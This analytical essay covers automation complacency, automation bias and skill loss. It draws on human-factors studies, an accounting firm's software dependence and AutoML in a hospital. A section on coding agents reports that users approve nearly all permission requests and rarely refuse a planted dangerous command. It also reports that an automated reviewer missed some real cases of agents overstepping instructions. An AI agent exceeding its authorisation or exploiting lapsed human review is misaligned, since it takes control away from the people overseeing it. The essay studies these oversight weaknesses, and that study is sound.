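Companies install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, but then ask the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge considered this a more serious irony than the vigilance problem. The computer can weigh more factors than a person can, more quickly and precisely, so the operator can't check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, because if the decisions were automated on the grounds that human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear what the operator should judge them by.

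More time doesn't fully solve this. The analyst can't repeat a search through hundreds of pipelines by hand, and would probably choose a worse model if they tried. However, checking a result can be much easier than producing it. The analyst can compare last month's predictions with the list of patients who returned, and can notice a mismatch without being better than the tool at building models.

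The task is also less paradoxical when the person and the machine are good at different things. The tool is better at finding the lowest loss on a given table, but the analyst may be better at noticing that the table contains a field that would not be available at prediction time. A human check for such fields makes sense even if a human check of the tool's search adds nothing. Bainbridge's objection is stronger for coding agents, because a library choice often has no score to check, and the agent may be able to draw on far more libraries than the user knows.

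Bainbridge suggested that if people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and criteria they can follow, even if this is less efficient. Otherwise, a person who disagrees with a decision can't trace where the disagreement begins. But she also cited a study in which computer aid made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer's as well.

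### Reliable systems and training

Operators of a very reliable plant get hardly any practice at diagnosing faults, unlike operators who deal with frequent alarms. Bainbridge's "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training. She discussed regular manual control and simulator practice as remedies, but noted that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training has to teach general strategies.

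This applies to technical choices with little change. Suppose the hospital's tool retrains monthly and one model in 50 has a serious fault. An analyst would meet such a fault about once every four years, and some would change jobs before meeting one. But a reliable tool may need very little human skill behind it if its faults do little harm or a simple comparison with real outcomes catches them, so some hospitals may not need to pay for training. Bainbridge had in mind industrial plants and aircraft, where one failure can be a disaster.

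### Status and pay

Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She thought this raised a general point about how much skill matters to people. Operators who keep their skill know they can take over if they have to. Without that skill, their job is boring but carries a lot of responsibility, and it gives them no chance to acquire the abilities they need to handle that responsibility.

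Skill also gives workers status, at work and outside it. Bainbridge wrote that when automation reduces a job to monitoring, workers may insist on high pay as the last symbol of a status that the work no longer justifies. Braverman, by contrast, described employers who split up skilled work to pay less for it. The hospital analyst may experience neither, because AutoML lets someone with little training build a model, which could easily raise their standing. An experienced modeller has more to lose if colleagues can now do passable versions of the same work.

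Automation doesn't have to make work worse. Bainbridge cited a preliminary study by Ekkers and colleagues in which a highly controllable process was associated with low stress, good health and a strong feeling of achievement, whether people or adequate automation controlled the process. These were correlations, so they don't show that controllability caused the benefits.

### What happens when the automation fails

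Researchers have since tested part of Bainbridge's argument by studying the out-of-the-loop problem, the difficulty people have in taking over a task that automation has been doing. Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes decisions using stored expert knowledge, and then made the system fail. People with low situation awareness, a poor grasp of what was happening in the task, took longer to decide after the failure. The amount of awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause of the loss was the shift from active to passive information processing.

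This is one of the closer early experiments to the readmission case because it used an expert system. Its main measure is less relevant than the suggested cause, because an analyst has time to decide slowly. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, make a similar argument about present-day AI advice. They argue that systems meant to support a decision often automate it unintentionally, and that the decision-maker risks becoming a passive supervisor who reflects and learns less.

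Later researchers asked whether the problem gets worse as automation does more. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, calls the expected pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. More automation should improve performance while it works and damage performance more when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, summarise the main evidence, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that Onnasch led in 2014. ("DOA" stands for degree of automation, which rises when a machine takes over more of a stage or moves on to later stages.)

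The meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated how consistently performance changed with the degree of automation. On a scale from −1 to +1, the average correlation was +0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after the automation broke down. These figures measure the consistency of the changes, not their size. In experiments that moved from automating the analysis of information to automating the choice of action, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, though this figure appears to rest on only two experiments. A recommender of technical choices makes the same move when it goes from scoring models to selecting one.

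The breakdown tests also differ slightly from the analyst's situation, because people had to resume a task after the automation stopped, whereas a leaking model keeps running and looks excellent. The meta-analysis counted mistakes such as following wrong advice as signs of poor situation awareness. The average correlation between automation and situation awareness was only −0.29. Awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two.

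An experiment that Wickens describes is a closer parallel to the leaking table. Participants steered a simulated robotic arm in one of three ways: by hand, with a line on the screen showing the route, or with an autopilot that followed the line. They had several hours of practice with accurate guidance. On the seventh trial, the researchers supplied wrong coordinates, so the guidance led the arm into a table. The autopilot gave the best results when the coordinates were right and the worst when they were wrong. The line on its own helped in normal use and did little harm when it was wrong. As with the billing field, the automation worked as designed, but with bad data.

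Wickens also reports a study of 48 people with experience of air traffic control. They used an aid whose advice on avoiding collisions was perfectly reliable at first. Then it recommended a maneuver that avoided one conflict but created another. Performance dropped on this first failure, but much less among those who had an extra display showing the aircraft's altitudes. For an analyst, the equivalent might be a view of when each field in the table gets its value. Wickens cautions that the study didn't test failures of a lower degree of automation, so it can't establish that a higher degree causes a larger drop in performance.

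### The dispute over nuclear operators

Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students, and that those four gave little support for the trade-off. But their table shows that only one of the four had a result for performance after a breakdown, a study of air traffic controllers that found no effect. At that stage, the evidence from skilled workers was mostly missing rather than negative. Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that the predictions might hold for simple work.

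In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) reported a test in which licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator, with different degrees of computer assistance. Situation awareness rose with more automation, although it had been predicted to fall, and the researchers did not find the expected effects on workload or on performance during a failure.

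Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, for five reasons:

- The failure was a valve in the plant that didn't close. The computer aid itself kept working, so it might even have helped the crews deal with the valve.
- The awareness measure asked which plant readings were important, not what those readings were at the time.
- The operators' own ratings did indicate more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation.
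- Only eight crews took part, which may be too few to detect a real difference.
- The study had no measure of routine performance, so it couldn't compare routine work with failures.

Jamieson and Skraaning answered these criticisms in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion.

The objection about the valve matters most for technical choices. The nuclear result is evidence that skilled people can work with a high degree of automation and still handle a fault elsewhere. It is much weaker evidence that they would notice when the aid's own advice was wrong, which is what the analyst has to do. But a narrow definition of automation failure would also be misleading, because what matters to the analyst is whether a fault has affected the recommendation. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) uses three aviation events to challenge such narrow definitions. An AutoML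 tool that ranks a model with data leakage above the others has no broken part, but its recommendation is still wrong.

Neither side's experiments test Bainbridge's claims about long-term loss of skill. Students who learn a task in a few hours have no established expertise to lose, and the nuclear crews arrived fully trained. These studies can show whether people lose track of a situation during a session, but testing the long-term claims requires following people for months or years.

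### Human variation as a safeguard

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend Bainbridge's argument beyond automation. They say that human factors engineering treats variation in how people work as a defect and tries to remove it through training, procedures, design and automation. In their view, all four depend on that variation, because designers imagine a version of the job that never fully matches the real one, and people adapt to cover the difference. Removing their freedom to adapt would therefore make the system less reliable.

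One of their examples comes from a study of anaesthetists who had new equipment for monitoring heart surgery patients. The standard display didn't let them follow rapid changes in blood pressure, so they worked out an elaborate set-up routine and repeated it before every operation. They came to call the resulting display the "normal" screen, although the designers had never provided it.

A hospital analyst might similarly phone a ward clerk about a strange column, which could uncover the billing field, or keep an old hand-built model for comparison, which could show that the new model's score is suspiciously high. No AutoML manual requires either habit, and a manager who wanted everyone to follow the same quick procedure might discourage both.

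Hollnagel and Dekker support their view with cases but don't measure how often variation helps and how often it harms. A hospital gains little protection if its analysts choose different algorithms only because they have heard of different ones. Variation helps when someone has noticed something about the data or patients at hand that the tool hasn't taken into account, and noticing it usually takes the knowledge that Bainbridge feared people would lose.

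## Why people stop checking a reliable recommender

Researchers have two terms for relying too much on automation. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less often than its fault rate and the stakes call for. Automation bias means following automated advice, or failing to act without it, despite available evidence that the automation is wrong. An analyst who installs each month's readmission model without opening its report may be complacent. One who opens the report, sees that the follow-up billing code drives the predictions, and installs the model anyway because the tool ranked it first shows automation bias. Complacency is harder to establish, because checking takes time and a tool that is nearly always right may not warrant much checking.

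### Where attention goes

Researchers mostly treated complacency and automation bias as separate problems until *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the studies of both and traced them to attention. Complacency occurs when people are handling several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. The hospital analyst is in this position if a new model arrives while they are fixing a dashboard and preparing for a meeting. Automation bias depends on similar processes, since a person can have the contradicting evidence on the screen and still give it too little attention to act on it.

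In their model, when a person skips a check and nothing bad happens, the check seems unnecessary, so the person skips more. How quickly this happens depends on the person, the situation and the automation.

Wickens predicts complacency using a model of eye movements. In this model, people are more likely to look at part of a display the more salient it is, the more they expect to find something there, and the more valuable the task it serves. They are less likely to look the more effort it takes. In an AutoML tool, the ranking of models might fill the first screen, while the list of influential fields is several clicks away. Each uneventful month also lowers the analyst's expectation of finding a leak in that list. Finding one would be as valuable as before, but the list's low salience, the effort of reaching it, and the analyst's falling expectations all make checking less likely. The model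 describes people scanning displays from moment to moment, so applying it to a monthly report is only an analogy.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice can't overcome it. This makes sense if uneventful use is part of the cause, because practice with a reliable system adds more of it. They also concluded that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions can't prevent it. The conclusion about training rests only on the kinds that researchers had tried by 2010, and better training might still help.

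### The flight-simulation experiments

The best-known evidence of complacency comes from Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. They had 40 people use a simple flight simulation on a PC for four 30-minute sessions. Participants tracked a moving target and managed the aircraft's fuel by hand, while automation monitored for system malfunctions. Participants also had to catch any malfunctions the automation missed.

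*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a closely matching experiment with 24 people. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions, in which the pointer on one of four gauges drifted from the centre. When the automation caught a malfunction, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

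For one group, the automation's reliability was constant. For half of this group, it caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block (87.5%), and for the other half it caught nine (56.25%). For the second group, reliability switched between these two levels every ten minutes. The researchers told everyone to concentrate on the two manual tasks, but warned them that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch any malfunctions it missed.

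The groups with constant and variable automation did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes. In every later block, the variable group caught significantly more of the malfunctions that the automation missed. Its detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's rate stayed low. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but didn't catch up. In the 1993 experiments, constant automation also led to substantially worse detection after about 20 minutes.

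The researchers were surprised that the level of reliability made no significant difference within the constant group. People whose automation missed seven malfunctions every ten minutes did not do significantly better than people whose automation missed two. Parasuraman and colleagues had expected consistency to matter because the psychologist Ellen Langer had argued that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and that the view hardens if the device keeps behaving the same way. Other evidence suggests that the level of reliability does matter. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

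Parasuraman and colleagues found that when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. In these experiments, reliable automation caused complacency only when people also had something else to do. An analyst who set aside an hour a month just for the model's report would be closer to the single-task condition, although that is very different from watching gauges continuously for two hours.

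### The first wrong recommendation

An AutoML tool can fail by producing no model, or it can recommend a bad one. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared these two kinds of failure in a simulation of environmental process control. Over several trials, an aid gave participants perfect help diagnosing faults, which made their diagnoses faster and more accurate and reduced their workload. Then, without warning, the aid disappeared for one group and gave wrong advice to another. A control group never had an aid.

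Both failures hurt performance, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice. When the aid disappeared, people took longer to reach a diagnosis but lost only a modest amount of accuracy. Wickens and colleagues interpret the effect of missing advice as complacency and that of wrong advice as automation bias. An analyst whose tool crashes has to think about what to do next, whereas a tool that ranks a model with data leakage first gives the analyst an answer that appears very good.

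They also measured only the first failure after a period of perfect help, because people who have seen an aid fail expect it to fail again. In a later talk, Wickens explained that people handle the first failure especially badly because it is totally unexpected. If a monthly model has a serious fault once in four years, nearly every such fault an analyst meets may be their first.

Automation bias can be large even among professionals who can see all the evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

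| Experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists did far better than the others when the suggestion was wrong, but still misread more than half of those mammograms. Moderate experience helped little. The gap between the two columns may overstate the harm, because correct suggestions probably raised the scores in the first column above what the radiologists would have achieved alone. The AI was also simulated, and it was wrong far more often than a hospital would accept from a real product.

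### When a check is worth its cost

Moray and Inagaki (2000) objected to the whole idea of complacency. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations, they argued that calling operators complacent blames them for missing signals when poor system design may be at fault. They also argued that checking rarely may be the best strategy. A person with several tasks can't watch everything, and even one who divides their attention perfectly will miss some faults, so a missed fault doesn't prove that someone checked too little.

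To decide whether someone did check too little, we need a standard for how much checking was worthwhile. A simple one is to check when

$$p \times d \times L > c$$

Here p is the probability that a recommendation is faulty, d is the probability that a check finds the fault, L is the loss avoided by finding it, and c is the effort the check takes. The analyst spends c on every check but avoids the loss only when there is a fault and the check finds it, so the left side is the average benefit of one check.

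Suppose a thorough check of the readmission model costs $100 of the analyst's time and finds 80% of serious faults, and that finding one saves the hospital $10,000. If 2% of models have a serious fault, a check is worth 0.02 × 0.8 × $10,000 = $160 on average, so the analyst should do it. If only 0.5% do, the check is worth $40, and the analyst should spend the time on something else. Checking breaks even at a fault rate of 1.25%.

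Two analysts who both skip the thorough check and have identical records may differ in whether they are complacent, because that depends on the fault rate. Skipping the check is complacent at a fault rate of 2%, even if every model so far has been fine, but not at 0.5%, even in a month when a faulty model gets through.

The rule applies to each kind of check separately. Looking at the five most influential fields might take a few minutes, cost $5 and find half of the serious faults. That check is worth $25 even at a fault rate of 0.5%, so an analyst who is right to skip the thorough check can still be wrong to skip this one. The benefit also depends on the analyst's skill. If declining skill halved d, the thorough check would no longer be worth its cost even at a fault rate of 2%.

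By this standard, the flight-simulation results still look like complacency, though the evidence isn't conclusive. The constant and variable groups had the same competing tasks and the same average number of malfunctions that the automation missed (4.5 per block if each subgroup was the same size). The variable group caught more of these malfunctions without doing measurably worse at tracking or fuel management, so it seems unlikely that both groups were monitoring optimally. However, Parasuraman and colleagues never told participants how bad a missed malfunction was compared with a badly balanced fuel tank. They also recorded which malfunctions people caught, which only indirectly measures how often people looked.

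*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task and measures how efficiently participants actually divided theirs. The best strategy was the same regardless of how reliable the automation was. In data from an earlier experiment, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently, which supports the idea of complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas under the feedback loop it should have gotten worse.

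### Why users rarely know the fault rate

The analyst can estimate the effort a check takes fairly easily, but p is much harder to estimate because serious faults are rare and the analyst can learn little about them from a short record. If 2% of models are faulty, the chance of 24 good months in a row is 0.98²⁴, or about 62%. If 0.5% are faulty, it is about 89%. Two good years are therefore likely at either rate, but the thorough check is worth doing only at the 2% rate. To be 95% confident that the rate is below the 1.25% break-even point, the analyst would need about 239 models in a row without a fault, or nearly 20 years of monthly models.

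People often draw conclusions from very little evidence. Aerossurance describes a near miss on a British railway in 2015, in which a team walked back from their worksite while trains were still running. They had done so earlier that day without incident, so they assumed it would be fine after lunch. The whole team later agreed that complacency had played a part.

The analyst's record is also misleading if they haven't been checking, because unnoticed faults look like successes. Suppose that 2% of models are faulty but that without a check the analyst notices only one fault in ten. The tool will appear to have a fault rate of 0.2%, which makes a thorough check seem worth $16. The analyst will then decide not to check, and so won't get the evidence that would change their mind. This can happen even to a careful person who follows the rule exactly, if they assume the apparent fault rate is the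 true one.

A long record may also be out of date. If the hospital changes how it exports its data or upgrades the tool, the fault rate can jump, and good results from before the change are weak evidence of how the tool will perform after it. A sensible analyst would check the first model after a change even if they skip the next five.

The loss is uncertain too, and patients and the hospital bear most of it, while the analyst gives up their own time to check. An analyst who weighs only the consequences for themselves will check less than the hospital would want, even if they know p exactly. Gemma Innes-Jones, whose work Aerossurance also discusses, suggests asking whether the person perceived the risk and whether they were willing to accept it, instead of labeling them complacent. An analyst who underestimates p needs better information, but one who judges the risk correctly and accepts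 it needs different incentives.

### Developers who paste without reading

*Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Zhou, Saghi et al., 2026) studied seven students and seven professional developers as each worked for an hour on their own or open-source projects. Participants thought aloud and could use any AI assistant. The researchers split the sessions into 2,013 actions and labelled each one that seemed to involve a cognitive bias, using 15 categories they had developed with a psychologist.

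In a study of 14 participants, researchers labelled 56.4% of the 808 actions that involved an AI assistant as biased, compared with about 44% of the rest. The category closest to automation bias was "suggester preference", which means preferring suggestions from an automated or more systematic source without evidence that they are better. It covered 102 actions by ten participants. The most common category, "instant gratification", covered 156 actions by 13 participants, who favoured a quick result over a good one.

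One professional with more than six years' experience needed a web dashboard but "did not want to deal with HTML". He asked ChatGPT for a complete solution in Python and pasted it in without reviewing it. When the code failed, he switched to another assistant and kept pasting code without reading it until a version ran without errors, seven minutes later.

This developer did check the code by running it. Running a program takes almost no effort and reliably reveals crashes, so it is an excellent first check. But d is close to zero for a data leak or an insecure login, because the program runs well with either. Someone who counts successful runs as evidence that an assistant is reliable will greatly underestimate how often it makes such mistakes.

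The percentages are weak evidence that developers check too little. Zhou and colleagues judged bias from what people did and said, without an independent measure of how much checking each suggestion deserved. Participants later undid or discarded 29.8% of the AI-related actions labelled as biased, but the study's figures imply almost the same rate, about 29%, for those without a label. For suggester preference, the rate was only 21.5%. We can't tell from an hour of observation whether these suggestions were mostly good or whether developers who accept code without question are also slow to find its faults.

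### Approving a coding agent's actions

Coding agents can ask for permission before they run commands or change files, which gives users many chances to check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of these requests, and warns of "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a figure of 97%.

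If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped checking. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

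This is the pattern to expect from Parasuraman and Manzey's feedback loop, and it appeared within a single session of software work. But the testers weren't working on their own code, so a destructive command would have done them little or no harm. Under the checking rule, someone with nothing to lose has no reason to read each request carefully, and developers may take more care with a real database. Low stakes are less able to explain the decline over the session, because the stakes stayed the same. The decline could still partly reflect differences between people, since testers who click through requests quickly may be more likely to reach 50 of them.

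Many users have stopped reviewing some or all requests. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands (text instructions to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written rules to approve certain commands automatically, and most of those rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything.

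They may still be supervising the agent. An Anthropic study of millions of interactions, summarised in Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, found that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to watch for signs of trouble instead of approving each step. That could be a better use of attention, given how poorly the testers did with individual requests. But it works only for problems that show up while the agent is running, and interrupting more often doesn't mean that users are interrupting at the right moments.

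Anthropic responded by handing the approvals to another automated system, which blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the tester experiment. The system became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans in August 2026. Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and an earlier version did less well on a small set of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, missing 17% of them. The company acknowledged that switching to the system could leave someone who carefully reviews every action worse off.

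The automated reviewer also targets different faults from those that matter most in technical choices. It is meant to stop actions that destroy data, leak secrets or exceed what the user authorised. It lets agents edit files inside the project without review, so it would not stop an agent from splitting the hospital's data at random or writing its own login system.

Users are more likely to see choices like these in a plan, which an agent can present before it starts work. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of permission requests. They probably reject some plans just because they want something else, but the gap suggests that the same people who approve individual commands with little thought will look more carefully when they have fewer decisions to make and each matters more. They would examine a random split this way only if the plan mentioned it.

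## How experienced practitioners lose skill

People who stop checking a reliable recommender also stop practising the judgement that checking requires. Suppose the hospital also employs a data scientist who built models by hand for ten years before the AutoML tool arrived, and who therefore, unlike the analyst, has skills to lose. Hardly anyone has measured whether people in her position lose them, so most of the evidence is about accountants who depended on one program for years, airline pilots, and doctors who use AI to help them look for growths in the bowel.

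### Why unused skill fades

Much forgetting is a failure to retrieve knowledge that is still there. If the data scientist regularly asks which columns will have a value on the day of discharge, the question comes to mind easily. After two years of letting the tool choose the columns, she would probably still understand data leakage if a colleague brought it up, but she might not think of it on her own while looking at a table.

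Practitioners also become less fluent in procedures they stop using. Someone who tunes decision trees every week can do it with little thought and has attention to spare for an odd result. After a long break, they have to work out each step again and may be too busy doing so to notice an odd result. Disuse may therefore slow people down before it causes errors, and this slowness gives them a good reason to go back to the tool.

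Delegation also removes the feedback that would reveal the decline. When the data scientist chose models herself, she could learn from a bad one where her judgement had gone wrong. She can't tell from the tool's good models how well she would have done alone. *Ontological deskilling*, a 2026 paper, describes a similar process in physicians, who lose opportunities for repetition, correction and consolidation when they delegate a task. Correction matters as much as repetition, because a person can repeat a bad habit for years.

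### Which skills fade fastest

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998), a meta-analysis of 53 articles, found that performance was about 1.4 standard deviations lower after more than a year without use. A drop of that size would put an average performer below roughly 92% of people at the original level. Cognitive skills faded faster than physical ones, and performance declined more on tasks that demand accuracy than on those that demand speed.

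Choosing a metric and spotting a leaking column are cognitive tasks that demand accuracy, so skill at them is vulnerable to decay. But the size of the loss measured in experiments probably doesn't apply to the data scientist. Those experiments typically teach people something new and then have them stop practicing entirely, whereas she has ten years of experience and still does parts of the work.

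Airline pilots are a closer match, because they are experts who still practise some of the time. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step, and recognising instrument failures. Bainbridge had expected fine manual control to deteriorate, so this result only partly supports her.

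Casner and colleagues tested the pilots only once and had no record of how well the same pilots had done these tasks before, so their study can't quite show that automation degrades these cognitive skills. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) summarise it as showing this in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, where they call the aviation research the best-established template for skill loss. Casner and colleagues also found that pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on the cognitive tasks. Mind-wandering might have weakened the pilots' skills, or pilots with weaker skills might have been less engaged to begin with.

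### Accountants who relied on one program

The case closest to AutoML is an accounting firm, because its software applied technical rules for specialists who remained responsible for the result. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) first described the firm, and Rinta-Kahila and colleagues returned to it in their 2023 paper on skill erosion. The firm had nearly 1,000 employees and kept the books for other companies, including energy companies with complicated assets.

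The software handled fixed assets, such as buildings, vehicles and machinery. A company spreads the cost of an asset over several years, but accounting rules and tax rules differ on how to do this. Suppose it buys a machine for €100,000 and writes off €10,000 a year in its accounts, while the tax rules allow €25,000 in the first year. Someone has to record and track the €15,000 difference, or the gap grows each year and becomes hard to trace. The law gave little practical guidance on filling in the forms, so accountants learned mainly by doing the work.

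In 2008 the firm bought a program that did most of this. Accountants entered the price of each asset and chose a depreciation method. The program calculated the figures for the accounts and the tax return, recorded the differences, and produced reports that looked like the tax office's own forms. It explained its calculations and prepared answers to questions the tax office might ask. The vendor updated it whenever the law changed. The accountants trusted it completely and saw no reason to doubt it.

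In 2015 managers replaced the fixed-assets software and the firm's main accounting system with a single system for everything. The new system had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. According to the 2018 paper, the accountants had been asked what the new system should do but couldn't say, because they didn't know everything the old software had done. One accountant recalled that the company had left out the function that recorded differences between the accounts and the tax return because it considered this a "luxury feature".

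Nobody did that work by hand either, because some of the accountants didn't know it existed. The two papers differ on who noticed. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2018) wrote that the accountants themselves found that the balance sheets didn't match, while Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2023) wrote that the tax agency and clients started asking about mismatches some months after the change. The papers also differ on how long the firm had used the program, which was over a decade in the 2018 paper and seven years in the 2023 paper. The 2023 paper draws on more interviews, but both depend on what people remembered. In both accounts, the problem came to light because figures didn't match, not because anyone realised they had forgotten something.

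The firm had to hire consultants from the old program's vendor, who traced the missing differences with a spreadsheet model and produced correct tax reports. One client asked how it could trust the firm's figures. When the head of the department, who knew fixed-asset accounting well, asked an accountant where certain numbers in a tax report came from, the accountant said only that they came from the program's report.

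Recovery took a lot of work:

- The accountants studied the tax rules and the old program's manual.
- They opened old client records in an offline copy of the program and worked backwards from its spreadsheets to find out how it had calculated the figures.
- They solved example cases together in workshops and wrote their own manuals.
- Managers sent them to outside courses and made attendance compulsory, which it hadn't been before.

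By mid-2017, about two years after the change, their skills were clearly improving. One accountant who had done mostly basic bookkeeping now spent most of her time on fixed assets and disliked it. The team leader, who had been deeply frustrated by the change, saw some benefit in having to understand the work again. The firm then resumed automating the repetitive parts.

### How reliance turned into skill loss

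Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the case with a model of feedback loops based on an existing pattern called "shifting the burden", in which people treat a symptom with a quick fix, which makes it easier to put off the slower remedy. At the firm, the symptom was the burden of fixed-asset accounting, the quick fix was the program, and the slower remedy was to do the work attentively until it became easier.

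They call this attentive way of working "mindful conduction" and divide it into three facets.

| Facet | What it involved at the firm | What happened with the program |
|---|---|---|
| Activity awareness | Carrying out or supervising the calculations and following the differences from year to year | Accountants entered the data and rarely opened the explanations |
| Competence maintenance | Keeping up with tax law and how to interpret it | The vendor built changes into the program, and one accountant often stopped listening during training |
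| Output assessment | Making sure that reports were correct before filing them | Accountants filed reports without examining them and pasted in the program's answers to the tax office |

Reliance and mindful conduction aren't opposites in this model. A person can leave every calculation to a program and still examine how it works, though few people at the firm did. The model connects the two through four loops. Two are balancing loops, which reduce the original burden, and two are reinforcing loops, in which a change feeds back and makes itself larger:

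- **Mindfulness loop (balancing).** A burdensome task makes people work attentively, which builds skill and eventually makes the task easier. The benefit comes with a delay.
- **Reliance loop (balancing).** A burdensome task makes people turn to the program, which makes the work easier immediately.
- **Individual skill-erosion loop (reinforcing).** Reliance makes people assume that everything is fine, so they work less attentively and their skill declines. The task would then be harder to do by hand, which increases their reliance.
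- **Organisational skill-erosion loop (reinforcing).** Reliance improves the firm's results, so managers see less reason to enforce training. Staff become less attentive and less skilled, and the firm needs the program more.

Because the mindfulness loop acts with a delay, using the program looks better than practicing in any given month. The reliance loop was strengthened further because the program was reliable, could handle nearly all the complexity of the task, and offered explanations. The explanations could have helped the accountants keep their skill, but they mostly had the opposite effect, because the accountants felt safe not reading them when they knew they were available.

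### Why nobody noticed

Before the accountants used the program, the tax office regularly contacted them about errors and unclear entries. These questions were a nuisance, but they also tested what the accountants knew. The program prevented most of the errors and supplied answers to the remaining questions, so the accountants lost both their practice and this test of their knowledge. They took the drop in questions as a sign that the work was going well.

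Managers saw faster work and fewer mistakes. They knew the firm needed some expertise and had made one accountant responsible for attending outside training and passing on the lessons. But they only encouraged the others to attend, and never assessed their skills. The responsible accountant disliked the decision to drop the program and left soon afterwards, and the firm lost much of its remaining knowledge. The managers who made that decision hadn't realised how much the program did or how heavily the staff depended on it.

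The accountants may not have been complacent, in the sense of checking too rarely, but they could still have practised too little. The program hardly ever made mistakes, so under the checking rule from the previous section, examining every report may not have been worth the effort. However, that rule counts only the faults that a check finds. Checking a correct report by hand also maintains a skill, which is valuable if the program might one day be unavailable.

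The case is persuasive evidence of how skill loss can stay hidden, but weak evidence of how common or large the loss is. Only four of the people interviewed had experienced the erosion, and the researchers never tested anybody's skills. One of the accountants in the 2018 paper hadn't done this work before the program arrived, so she had failed to acquire the skill rather than lost it. A badly planned change of software could also partly explain the missing entries. A highly skilled team might have made the same mistake if nobody had told them that the new system lacked the function, although they would probably have recognised the problem sooner.

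The researchers also asked other professionals to assess the model, and they found it understandable and relevant to their work. Their responses suggest that the loops describe a familiar experience, but they aren't evidence that each link causes the next. Earlier research on office software is mixed. The 2018 paper cites studies in which long-term users of decision aids knew less about auditing. It also cites a study of company-wide planning software that found no deskilling, and another in which employees knew less about the task but more about the system. A data scientist could similarly forget how to tune tree-based models but become very good at directing the tool that tunes them.

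### Endoscopists before and after AI

The strongest numerical evidence of experts losing skill comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four centres in Poland. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

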